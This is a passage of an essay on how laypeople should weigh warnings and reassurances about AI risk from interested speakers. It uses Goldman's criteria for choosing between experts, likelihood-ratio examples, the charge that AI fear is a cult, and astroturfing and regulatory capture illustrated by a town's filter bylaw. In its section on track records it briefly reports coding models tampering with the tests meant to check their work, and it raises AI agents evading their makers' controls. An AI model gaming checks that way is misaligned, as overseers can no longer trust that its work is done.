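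People in Amodei's position can't avoid attack by changing what they say. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, describe Wilma, who sits on the board of a coal company. Her critics will call her biased if she says people exaggerate the problem of acid rain, and a hypocrite for working in coal if she says the problem is serious. Critics can likewise attack an AI executive's reassurances because he has a product to sell, and his warnings because he is building the thing he warns about. Since they can attack him whatever he says, their attacks can't show which statement is true.

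Krabbe and Walton think Wilma's job gives her critics a good reason to ask her for more evidence, as long as they let her provide it. She might, for example, point to an investigation by an independent agency.

In the posthumous essay collection *God in the Dock*, C. S. Lewis invents a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver realises that he can assume his opponents are wrong and explain how they became so silly, without ever refuting them. Lewis called this "Bulverism" and complained that everyone can do it all day long. People do it in the AI debate when they attribute someone's worry to reading too much science fiction, or someone's calm to owning shares in Nvidia.

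Suppose, Lewis writes, that he believes he has a large balance at the bank, and you suspect wishful thinking. To find out, you have to go through the accounts yourself rather than study his psychology. His wishes matter only if his sums are wrong, in which case you can ask what led him astray.

That advice works when you can see the accounts. But suppose Lewis wants a loan from you and the bank won't tell you his balance. You have only his word for it, so it matters a great deal that he wants the money.

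### When you have to take someone's word

*Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* distinguishes between answering an argument and doubting a statement that rests on someone's say-so, a distinction Lewis's example leaves out. You can examine the reasons in an argument without trusting whoever gave them, but a statement made without reasons depends on the credibility of the person who makes it.

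The AI debate contains many arguments that readers can check for themselves and many reports that they have to take on trust. In his a16z essay, Andreessen argues that AI won't decide to kill us because it isn't alive and has no goals, any more than a toaster does. Readers can assess that argument without knowing what he owns. A chess program isn't alive either, and it probably doesn't want anything, but it will still take an undefended queen. So Andreessen needs a further argument to show that lifeless software can't work against people. But when an employee of an AI company describes how an unreleased model behaved in a test, outsiders can't repeat the test, so her motives matter, and they matter equally whether she says the model behaved alarmingly or perfectly.

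Most people can't check much of the technical evidence, even when researchers publish it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- The experts' arguments. A layperson may be unable to judge the premises but can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves them unanswered. Goldman warns against giving much credit for speed and polish, since a well-coached witness has both.
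- Agreement from other experts.
- Other experts' opinion of the two rivals, including their formal qualifications.
- The experts' interests and biases.
- Their track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence of all.

Interests are often among the easiest of these to discover, which may be why arguments about AI often turn to them. Goldman thinks they can settle which expert to believe when one is clearly biased, the other isn't, and the layperson has nothing else to go on. That seldom happens with AI, because the people who know most about it usually work in it.

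An expert with a stake in the answer isn't necessarily lying. In *Making Sense of Science*, the science journalist Cornelia Dean recalls nuclear engineers who would have risked putting themselves out of business by admitting doubts about nuclear power, but she doesn't think they lied. She also notes that men with prostate cancer often find that surgeons recommend surgery and radiologists recommend radiation. A patient who ignored both would be left with advice from people who don't treat prostate cancer. He would do better to ask each doctor about survival rates and side effects, compare the answers, and give less weight to the recommendations.

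### How much is a warning worth?

Invented numbers make the effect of a motive easier to see. Suppose you initially think there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous. An interested speaker, who gains from alarm, would warn you with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it isn't. A disinterested speaker would warn you with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it isn't.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 new technologies, 100 are dangerous. The interested speaker warns about 90 of the dangerous ones and 540 of the 900 harmless ones, so 90 of her 630 warnings, or about 14%, are correct. The disinterested speaker warns about 60 of the dangerous ones and 90 of the harmless ones. He misses more of the dangers, but 60 of his 150 warnings, or 40%, are correct.

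A quicker method uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the warning if the danger is real divided by its probability if the danger isn't. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 for the interested speaker and 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 for the disinterested one. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, and a warning multiplies the first number by the ratio. The odds become 1.5 to 9, or about 14%, after the interested speaker's warning, and 6 to 9, or 40%, after the disinterested speaker's.

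An exploiter would warn you whether or not the danger was real, so the warning is equally likely in both cases. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the chance that the danger is real stays at 10%. Warnings from a hundred exploiters would also leave it at 10%, because each one multiplies the odds by 1.

Exploiters do damage when listeners mistake them for independent, disinterested experts. If you started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and made this mistake with three exploiters, you would multiply the odds by 6 three times. That would give odds of 216 to 9, or 96%. When you discovered the mistake, you should go back to 10%. The 86-point drop could easily feel like learning that AI is safe, but you have only given up confidence you should never have had, and the discovery doesn't justify going below 10%.

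A warning would push the estimate below 10% only if warnings were more likely when there is no danger than when there is one. That could happen if, for example, con artists avoided real dangers because competent officials were already working on them and could expose the con. The American cases don't suggest such a pattern, since Joseph McCarthy exploited a real danger and Mike Warnke, the supposed satanic priest, exploited an imaginary one.

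Exploiters also weaken other people's warnings. Suppose four strangers warn you about AI. Each has a one in four chance of being disinterested, and is otherwise an exploiter who always warns. A disinterested speaker warns with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it isn't, so the probabilities for a stranger are 0.9 and 0.775, a ratio of about 1.16. If you initially put the probability of danger at 10%, all four warnings raise it only to about 17%, whereas one warning from a speaker you knew to be disinterested would raise it to 40%. Exploiters therefore make the number of warnings a poorer guide to whether AI is dangerous, and a community that has heard too many exploiters may ignore a real danger.

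A sincere warning can also have a likelihood ratio of 1. Someone who would fear AI whatever the evidence showed would give the same warning if AI were safe, so the warning is no better evidence than an exploiter's. The McMartin interviewers meant well, but their techniques could produce accusations against an innocent man. A warning is useful evidence to the extent that the speaker would have stayed quiet if there were no danger, and sincerity is only a rough guide to that.

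### Speakers who copy each other

Multiplying the ratios works only if the speakers made up their minds separately. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe everything he believes. Each follower is therefore exactly as reliable as the guru, but a listener who has heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers.

Goldman proves this with the same kind of ratio. Once the guru has warned you, a follower's warning adds information only if the follower is more likely to agree with a true warning than with a false one. A blind follower always agrees with both, so the ratio of those probabilities is 1. The ratio is also 1 for a follower who agrees with 80% of true warnings and 80% of false ones.

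Suppose a disinterested expert has already raised your estimate to 40%. The second speaker could be:

- a blind follower, who leaves it at 40%
- a colleague who goes through the first expert's reasons looking for mistakes, and would end up agreeing with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.45 if it isn't, which raises it to 57%
- an equally good expert who has never heard of the first and did her own research, which raises it to 80%.

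Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who spoke up in support of Jacob Coxon in September 2026, worked at Anthropic, which he had just left, and had presumably read many of the same papers. But they were also specialists who could have disagreed with him. Their support was some evidence that he was right, though weaker than three warnings from people who had never met.

Surveys have a similar weakness because, as Goldman points out, even experts who have never influenced each other have often learned from the same third person. The AI researchers who answered the surveys on extinction are therefore fewer independent sources than they appear to be. The same is true of the technology investors who tell each other that the danger is imaginary. A small group whose members have checked their conclusions separately can deserve more trust than a large group whose members haven't. Goldman says he wouldn't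 side with creationists against evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists, partly because he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders.

### Warnings that cost the speaker something

A speaker who loses by giving a warning might stay quiet even about a real danger. Suppose she would speak up with probability 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.02 if it isn't. If you initially put the probability of danger at 10%, her silence should lower your estimate only to about 7%. A warning from her should raise it to 62.5%, because she is 15 times as likely to give one if the danger is real. Her warning is stronger evidence than the disinterested speaker's because she would so rarely sound a false alarm.

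Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of reports funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies might pay to study the drugs they expect to do well. Either way, a company-funded report that criticises the drug is rare and deserves attention.

This reasoning works only if you know whether the speaker stands to gain from what they say, which is hard to tell for AI company staff. A warning might bring regulation and frighten customers, or it might impress investors. Andreessen suggests that it also flatters the people who give it. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's reply to Robert Oppenheimer's public guilt about the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." The quotation is a strange choice for this purpose,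 because although Oppenheimer may well have been boasting, the bomb had still destroyed Hiroshima.

The resignations are easier to interpret, because people who give up money to speak have at least one clear interest in staying quiet. That makes the resignations better evidence than a warning from someone who keeps the job and the shares, though people who give up money for a belief can still be mistaken.

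### Investors and safety researchers

The same arithmetic applies to people who say AI is safe. These numbers are also invented, and each row starts from a 10% chance of danger.

| Speaker and message | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it isn't | The 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An investor in AI reassures you | 0.8 | 0.95 | 8.6% |
| An investor in AI warns you | 0.2 | 0.05 | 31% |
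| A safety researcher warns you | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| A safety researcher reassures you | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1.8% |

An investor's reassurance about AI and a researcher's warning are both weak evidence of how dangerous it is, because you could have predicted them. A warning from the investor or reassurance from the researcher would be much stronger evidence.

Andreessen says that AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers" and that we should treat their statements accordingly. That is fair if it means giving their word less weight. Goldman worries that the members of a whole field may habitually exaggerate their findings to outsiders to win funding. He thinks laypeople will have trouble detecting this, because the other experts they might consult share the bias. But researchers who promise that AI will cure diseases also need grants, and venture capitalists need investors for their funds.

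One test for such a bias is whether a field ever publishes results that make its subject look less urgent. AI safety researchers sometimes do. In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had received large grants from the AI safety funder Open Philanthropy, reported that the chatbots it tested had given teams no significant help in planning a biological attack. Those chatbots are now long out of date, so the finding offers little reassurance about current ones. But it does show that people with safety funding don't always report danger, so their warnings are at least some evidence of it.

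A speaker's motive doesn't matter for the parts of an argument that readers can check. Andreessen argues that AI won't cause mass unemployment because new technology has always led to more jobs at higher wages. Without knowing anything about his investments, an economist can compare that claim with two centuries of employment records and ask whether a machine that does every job would break the pattern.

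### When does explaining a belief undermine it?

Critics of AI safety often attribute the fear of AI to psychological or social causes as well as money. To see when such an explanation matters, suppose you think it is ten past four because the clock on the wall shows that time. Then somebody tells you that the clock stopped yesterday. You have lost your reason for the belief, because the clock would have shown ten past four whatever the time was, but it might still be ten past four.

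Lewis thought that a belief is worthless if it can be fully explained by causes, without mentioning reasons. But the working clock also causes your belief, and that doesn't make the belief worthless. The philosopher Guy Kahane gives a better test in his 2011 paper on evolutionary debunking arguments. The critic must show what explains the belief and that this explanation is "off track", meaning that it has nothing to do with whether the belief is true. In the earlier example, this means showing that the process has a likelihood ratio of 1.

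The critic also has to explain why people hold the belief now, which may not be why they first adopted it. An engineer might start worrying about AI because all her flatmates do. If she then spends five years testing AI models and is still worried, their influence explains how she got interested in the subject but no longer fully explains her belief, so a critic would have to find something wrong with her tests.

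Many popular explanations of people's views on AI are incomplete. Science fiction may have given some researchers the idea of a machine that turns on its makers, and owning a lot of company stock may make an executive less worried about AI. But we can't tell from either fact what the person would have believed if the evidence had been different.

### Is fear of AI the product of a cult?

The most ambitious explanation of this kind is that the fear comes from a cult. Karpf has joked that Rationalism is to Silicon Valley what Scientology is to Hollywood. Andreessen made the charge at greater length in 2023, inserting AI phrase by phrase into a definition of millenarianism, the belief that a coming upheaval will transform society. He found the match so obvious that he was surprised more people hadn't seen it.

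The match is looser than he thinks. He also expects a transformation. In his own essay, he predicts that AI may save the world, calls developing it a moral obligation, and describes it as quite possibly the best thing our civilisation has ever created. People who predict enormous changes tend to sound alike whether they are right or wrong, so the resemblance is weak evidence in either case.

The cult theory does predict that the fear should be hard to find before the Rationalists existed. But Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip us, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. The Rationalist community formed about half a century later, so it can't have been the source of the idea, though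 it could still have turned it into a dogma.

The best-known people worried about AI also disagree a lot, whereas Goldman's blind followers should copy their leaders, as members of a cult would. Amodei was debating strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013, then went on to build the kind of AI that Yudkowsky wants to stop. According to Alexander, Paul Christiano has put the chance of doom at 50/50 shortly after AI reaches human level, while Daniel Kokotajlo's overall figure is about 80%. But members of a church can argue about doctrine for centuries without questioning whether God exists. Nearly all these people assume that AI far more capable than humans is possible and may arrive soon, and their disagreements are no evidence that they have examined that assumption properly.

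Finally, we would expect a cult's beliefs not to respond to evidence. Andreessen asks what would falsify the fear of AI, and complains that he rarely gets an answer. Goldman's discussion of track records suggests where to look for one, since laypeople can test experts by waiting to see whether their predictions come true. For example, ordinary people today can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens.

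The worriers' record so far is mixed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by Amodei, Christiano and others, warned that AI systems might learn to score well without doing what their designers wanted. Coding models later did this, for example by tampering with the tests meant to check their work. But Amodei's fears about GPT-2 now look excessive. The sceptics have also made mistakes. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said on a podcast that no language model would ever learn from text that an object resting on a table moves when you push the table. By the following year, chatbots were correctly answering questions about such situations.

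These were all modest predictions, and being right about coding models doesn't guarantee being right about extinction. A forecast of extinction is also hard to check, since no one would survive to confirm it. Track records can help a layperson decide whose judgement to trust on the steps that might lead there, such as whether AI agents will evade their makers' controls.

The cult theory does not explain where the fear came from or why people outside the community share it. A milder version is quite plausible. People who live, work and date within one small circle probably become more confident than their evidence warrants, and a listener should give their agreement much less weight than she would give the agreement of as many independent people. Karpf also calls the future they expect imaginary, but he would need a separate argument for that. A listener who ignored every Rationalist would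 return to her original 10%, and would still have to weigh Turing's argument, the results of tests on AI systems, and the opinions of researchers who have never belonged to the community.

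## Do exploiters make a movement or its laws less legitimate?

Even if AI is as dangerous as the most worried researchers think, people could have good reason to reject a law meant to reduce the danger. It's easier to see why with a danger that anyone can measure. Suppose old pipes in a town of 10,000 homes are leaching lead into the drinking water. A company that makes filters secretly pays for a parents' campaign, and its lawyer drafts a bylaw requiring every home to have a filter with a feature found only on the company's $400 model. Other filters remove lead just as well for $100. The council hears from hundreds of worried parents and passes the bylaw. The town's children are safer, but residents have paid $3 million more than they needed to without being told why.

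The council could also have followed a fair process and reached the wrong answer. It might have published its evidence, listened to objections and allowed any effective filter, only for the laboratory to admit later that it had mixed up its samples. The bylaw would then have been a waste of money, but residents would have had little reason to complain about how the council adopted it.

### By, for and with the people

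The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons for citizens to accept a government's decisions. Decisions have input legitimacy if citizens could take part and the government responded to what they wanted. They have output legitimacy if they work. Input legitimacy corresponds to government "by the people" in Abraham Lincoln's phrase, and output legitimacy to government "for the people".

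Schmidt (2012), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a third kind, "throughput" legitimacy, or governing with the people. It concerns what officials do between hearing the public's demands and producing a policy. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge it by whether officials must answer for their decisions, whether outsiders can see what they do, and whether the process includes a wide range of groups. They were writing about the European Union, where many decisions pass through committees far from voters, but other researchers have applied the idea to Dutch water management and Finnish forests.

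Scholars often assume that good results can make up for a lack of participation, or the reverse. Schmidt and Wood argue that a good process can't make up for poor results or a lack of participation, but a bad process can cast doubt on both the results and the participation. If the town's residents learn who drafted the bylaw, they will wonder whether the parents spoke for anyone and whether the expensive filter was necessary.

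The filter company did damage in all three ways. The councillors thought they were hearing from parents who had organised themselves, but the company had paid for the leaflets and chosen the demand. Rival manufacturers and residents on low incomes had no reason to object to a technical clause, because they didn't know it favoured anyone. The bylaw also cost four times as much as it should have.

The three kinds of damage don't always go together. If the company had secretly funded the parents but the bylaw had allowed any filter, the result would have been fine, but the process would still have been dishonest. If the company had openly asked for a monopoly and the council had agreed, nobody would have been deceived, but residents would still have overpaid.

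Output legitimacy also depends on whose interests count. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, points out that Lincoln's formula treats "the people" as one body, although its members may want incompatible things. The filter company's shareholders may live in the town, and the bylaw serves them very well. So we have to ask who gains from a law and who bears the burden, as well as whether it works.

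AI laws start with some public support, whoever lobbies for them. R Street cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, and 25% rated its benefits as high. But worrying about AI isn't the same as supporting a particular bill. A company that writes a bill's details can cite the poll as if those 57% had approved them.

These standards fit governments better than movements, since a movement can't make anyone obey it. PauseAI doesn't need majority support to march through San Francisco. But it should be honest about whom it speaks for, and its supporters should be able to find out whose purposes their work serves.

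### The harm to supporters and the harm to everyone else

Imagine that one of the parents spent 50 hours going door to door with a petition because she wanted clean water. She would probably have done it without the company's leaflets, but she might not have given up a single evening to sell $400 filters. By hiding its role, the company used her time and good name for a purpose she hadn't agreed to, which would be wrong even if its filter were the best on the market.

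Campaigners do care who backs them. Two organisations left OpenAI's child-safety coalition once they learned who was behind it, and the church group in Sharp County did not want alcohol money. Others might have stayed if someone had asked them honestly, and concealment is a problem because it prevents anyone from asking.

Thomas Metcalf makes a different argument, about people who never joined the movement. His *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) describes capture as powerful organisations using regulations "to unjustly enrich themselves". He thinks that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, that captured safety rules would probably cause various harms and injustices, and that few writers have taken the problem seriously. He argues for caution, not for leaving AI unregulated, and reviews and criticises several proposals for reducing the risk of capture.

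A law can enrich companies without doing so unjustly. A law requiring brakes on cars enriches brake makers, but drivers get something they need at a competitive price. The filter company's extra $3 million is different, because residents got nothing in return for it and paid it only because there was no competition.

Whether a law harms the public can depend on what you compare it with. Residents of the town are better off with the bylaw than with lead in their water, so a defender of the company could say that everybody gained. But the residents are $3 million worse off than under a bylaw that allowed the cheaper filters. This second comparison is the fair one if the council could realistically have passed such a bylaw. If the company would have used its influence to block any other version, the council could only choose between this bylaw and lead in the water, but the company is to blame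 for limiting the choice.

In AI policy, Metcalf's argument is so far mostly a warning about the future, because large companies have mainly tried to weaken or block rules. His wording fits that behaviour less well, since a company that stops a bill isn't using a regulation to enrich itself. But the injustice can be similar. If an AI company blocks a cheap safety requirement and its model later injures people, the company has saved money at their expense, much as the filter company profited at the residents' expense.

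### Doesn't every coalition include someone who profits?

A nurses' union that campaigns for more staff on hospital wards wants both safer patients and jobs for nurses. Farmers also profit from the food aid they support, and builders from the housing they support. If having a self-interested supporter were enough to make a law illegitimate, hardly any law or repeal of a law would be legitimate, because someone gains from each.

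Some theories of democracy expect people to pursue their own interests in politics. Schmidt and Wood trace their standards of inclusiveness and openness partly to American theorists such as David Truman and Robert Dahl, who saw competition between interest groups as a normal part of democratic government. On this view, a filter company has as much right to address the council as anybody else, and the council should also hear from the company's competitors and customers.

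A rule that support from exploiters makes a movement illegitimate would also be easy to abuse, because opponents could discredit a movement by sending it a donation and telling the newspapers. Under such a rule, the KGB could have discredited the nuclear freeze campaign just by handing out leaflets for it. A sensible standard has to depend on things a movement can control, such as what it accepts, what it hides and what it asks for.

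A rival filter maker might still object that the company had $50,000 to spend on leaflets and he had none. With disclosure, residents would have known who paid for the leaflets, but they would still have received a hundred of the company's for every one of his. Openness prevents deception, but it doesn't make influence equal. And a council that openly sells a monopoly to the highest bidder is still treating its residents badly. A law can therefore be faulted either for concealment or for the content of its rules.

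### Real people with hidden sponsors

People often use "astroturfing" for any campaign with money behind it. *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to 1985, when Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas received many letters opposing his plan to raise taxes on alcohol. He supposedly remarked that a Texan can tell grass roots from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. It isn't clear who wrote the letters. The alcohol lobby might have written and posted them all, or it might have drafted them for real voters, who then signed and posted them.

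Alloing and colleagues therefore ask separately whether the supporters are genuine and whether the sponsor is open about its role. They call an open sponsor "sincere", although a company can openly pay for a message it doesn't believe. The grid below applies their distinction to the town with lead in its water.

| | The company gives its name | The company hides |
|---|---|---|
| **Real parents** | The parents' leaflets say that the company paid for them. | The parents' leaflets don't mention the company. |
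| **Invented parents** | Actors play worried parents in an advertisement with the company's logo. | The company's staff pose as worried parents online. |

It is worst when a company both invents parents and conceals its own role, because the council learns nothing true about what residents want. Concealing its role by working through real parents is less dishonest but harder to detect, since a reporter who calls them will find that they exist and mean what they say. OpenAI's coalition was of this second type, as was the Sierra Club's campaign against coal while the club was secretly taking money from the gas industry.

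All of this applies whether or not the message is true. Alloing and colleagues note that astroturf campaigns can spread accurate information. The filter company's leaflets might be completely accurate about the effects of lead on children's brains.

### What happens to trust when a front group is exposed?

An exploiter who gets caught may also harm groups that had nothing to do with him. Walker and Le's *Poisoning the Well* (2022) was the first study to test this. Participants learned that a local advocacy organisation was a front for a corporation in one experiment and for a think tank in the other. Walker and Le also varied whether they called the sponsor highly reputable, called it disreputable, or said nothing about its reputation. In both experiments, the revelation significantly lowered people's trust in advocacy groups in general. Walker and Le think that people blamed all advocacy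 groups for what one had done.

Distrusting other groups after one is exposed as a front may be less unfair than it sounds. Someone who had assumed that front groups were very rare has reason to trust the next group slightly less after hearing of one in an ordinary town. But honest groups still lose trust because of a deception they took no part in, and they can't easily prove that they have no secret sponsor.

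Lock and Seele (2017), in *The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity*, studied the group that does the deceiving. They used a real case from Switzerland, where voters were about to vote on banning signing bonuses and severance payments for senior executives. A job agency offered students work posting online comments against the ban, which involved opening email accounts under false names and posing as critical citizens. The agency was working for the public relations firm that ran the opposition campaign for Switzerland's main business lobby. The lobby denied any involvement, and the job agency and the public relations firm said they had acted on their own account.

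Lock and Seele gave business students at a German university one of two versions of this story, set in an invented country called Ikmania. One version described the fake comments. In the other, a pro-business student association openly allied with the business lobby. Usable responses came from 82 students. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.82 for the organisation behind the fake comments and 3.58 for the open alliance. Students also rated the first organisation as less authentic, at 3.3 against 3.74, but that difference was not quite statistically significant.

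The difference in trust is unlikely to be due to chance, though with so few students the true gap could be as small as a third of a point or as large as 1.2 points. It is harder to tell what caused the difference, because the two stories differ both in whether the sponsor was open and in whether the supporters were real. Students may have minded the false names much more than the hidden sponsor, so the experiment can't show how people would react to a campaign like OpenAI's, whose members were real organisations.

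Even the open alliance scored below the middle of the scale. Lock and Seele suggest that astroturfing may have made people suspicious of honest campaigns too, which would fit Walker and Le's result. But business students might distrust anyone who defends executives' bonuses. The students who thought such tactics were common also trusted the organisations less. Here too the cause could run either way, since a distrustful person is likely to assume that such tactics are common.

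A campaign that nobody exposes can do a different kind of damage. In an experiment on climate change, people who used astroturf websites became more uncertain about its causes and the human role in it than people who used grassroots websites. Naming ExxonMobil as the site's funder made no apparent difference. DeSmog's *The Science of Astroturfing* (2011) doubts that this result would hold outside the laboratory. It isn't clear what the company's name meant to the participants, and when journalists expose a front group, readers usually get much more information and a good deal of outrage.

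DeSmog, which investigates climate misinformation, has an obvious interest in believing that exposure works, but its explanation is still plausible. If a funder's name means little to readers on its own, a line of small print may satisfy disclosure law without helping anyone. Residents of the town would learn almost nothing from "Paid for by Clearwater Holdings." They need to know that Clearwater is the only company whose filter meets the proposed standard.

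### Would people react the same way to AI campaigns?

The basic reaction probably carries over, since Walker and Le's explanation doesn't depend on the subject of the campaign, but the size of the effect might be quite different. Most Americans already distrust the leaders of AI companies, so many may assume that a company is behind any campaign about AI. They would then learn little from an exposure they didn't already suspect. On the other hand, most people know few AI groups by name, and might find it hard to tell an exposed group from the rest.

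Survey experiments also usually measure trust soon after the revelation, whereas outside the experiment people forget and the accused group can reply. President Reagan's charge of foreign influence on the nuclear freeze movement hardly changed public support for a freeze. But that was support for a policy, which people can still want after losing trust in its campaigners.

The experiments measure how far trust falls after deception is exposed, not whether a group deserves trust. A skilful front group will score well if nobody catches it, while an honest charity may score badly because of someone else's scandal. There would still be a case against deceiving supporters even if trust never fell.

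### What do sincere campaigners owe the public?

Campaigners can't choose who agrees with them. If the filter company praises the parents in a press release, the parents don't have to denounce it or stop campaigning. They do have duties if they know something about the company's role that the public would want to know, or if they accept something from the company.

Groups should at least disclose such gifts, including what the donor stands to gain, but they have a selfish reason not to. Suppose a group would lose 5% of its supporters by announcing a company's gift. If it keeps the gift secret, it loses no supporters unless a reporter finds out, in which case it loses 40%. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the group loses 4% of its supporters on average by keeping the secret, slightly fewer than by announcing the gift.

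That calculation leaves out the movement's other groups. Suppose there are five, each the same size as the first, and each would lose 3% of its supporters in the scandal. The movement's total loss from exposure would then equal 55% of one group's supporters, and the average loss from secrecy would be 5.5% of one group's supporters. Openness would be better for the movement as a whole, though not for the group with the secret. This is a reason for movements to agree on disclosure rules in advance instead of leaving each group to decide when a cheque arrives.

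Such rules need someone to enforce them. Lock and Seele describe a European Union code under which lobbyists must say who they are and whom they work for, or face temporary exclusion from the lobbying register. According to the register's annual reports, nobody was excluded for breaking that rule between 2012 and 2015. It seems likelier that checks were lax than that every lobbyist complied.

Refusing money is a bigger sacrifice, and disclosure is often enough. A charity with a budget of $1 million can take $20,000 from a filter company, disclose it, and still criticise the company's filters. If the company provides $600,000, criticising it could mean losing the money and dismissing half the staff. If the charity stays silent, its supporters can't tell whether it has no complaints or is afraid of losing the funding. Public First Action may be in a similar position with Anthropic's money.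 The best evidence of its independence would be for it to oppose a bill that Anthropic wants.

Groups should also ask who funds a coalition before they lend their names to it. A small charity can't investigate every coalition that invites it to join, but it can decline if it gets no answer. Whoever conceals a sponsor still bears most of the blame.

The hardest duty is to oppose an ally's self-serving clauses. The parents might discover the $400 requirement a week before the vote. If they object, the company may withdraw its support, and the council may drop the whole bylaw. They might reasonably decide that an overpriced filter is better than another year of lead. Health groups faced a similar choice over the tobacco law that Philip Morris supported.

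The parents can still urge the council to vote yes, but they shouldn't keep quiet about the $3 million, because other residents will be paying it and haven't agreed to the bargain. They should tell the council that the clause is unnecessary and ask it to allow other filters, or at least to review the requirement after a year. If the council knowingly accepts the cost, residents can hold it responsible at the next election.

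Nathan Calvin did something like this when he criticised Anthropic's draft bill, although he and Anthropic had both supported rules for AI. It is easier to criticise a draft than a bill that is about to pass. AI safety campaigners will face a harder case if a company offers to support a strong law in return for a clause that helps it against its competitors.

People who oppose AI regulation have the same duties. An oncologist who sincerely believes that strict rules would delay new cancer drugs may appear in an advertisement that AI investors paid for, but she should make sure viewers know who paid. She should also read the investors' whole bill, and if it would protect AI companies from lawsuits by injured patients, she should say whether she supports that part.

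### Open and hidden alliances

When an alliance is open, supporters can leave, voters can discount what they hear, competitors can object, and officials know which clauses to check closely. Lock and Seele quote the communication scholars Kathy Fitzpatrick and Michael Palenchar, who make a similar distinction. Coalitions and front groups both use money and organisation to get what they want, but coalitions do so "in the light of day", while front groups exist to mislead.

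A hidden alliance takes those chances away even if the resulting law is excellent. The filter company might object that residents would have rejected a good bylaw out of prejudice against its motives. Sometimes that would be true, since people do judge mixed motives harshly. But the company is a poor judge of whether residents are being prejudiced or sensible, because it profits from deciding that they are prejudiced.

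An employee who secretly passes documents to a safety group, or a donor in a country that jails critics, may need anonymity for protection from someone more powerful. A company worth billions usually doesn't need that protection, and it could often get its views heard under its own name. An anonymous donor's money can still influence a group, even when the anonymity is justified, so the group should at least disclose that it has a large donor it can't name.

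Openness also has drawbacks. Anthropic made itself an easy target for critics by announcing its gift to Public First Action. If the public punishes disclosed gifts more than it investigates hidden ones, companies will learn to hide their gifts. Critics of an open alliance can avoid encouraging this by attacking the clauses it wants in a law and saving their harshest words for donors who conceal their identity.

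Finally, suppose the town learns about the filter company two years after the bylaw passed, when most homes have filters and the children's lead levels have fallen. The discovery gives the council good reason to vote again, this time after reviewing the company's invoices and hearing from its competitors, but it doesn't show that the bylaw was a mistake. Residents who removed their filters in protest would expose themselves to lead again. They may still want their $3 million back, but they will have much less reason to object to the law if the council votes to keep the filters and drop the clause that excluded cheaper ones.
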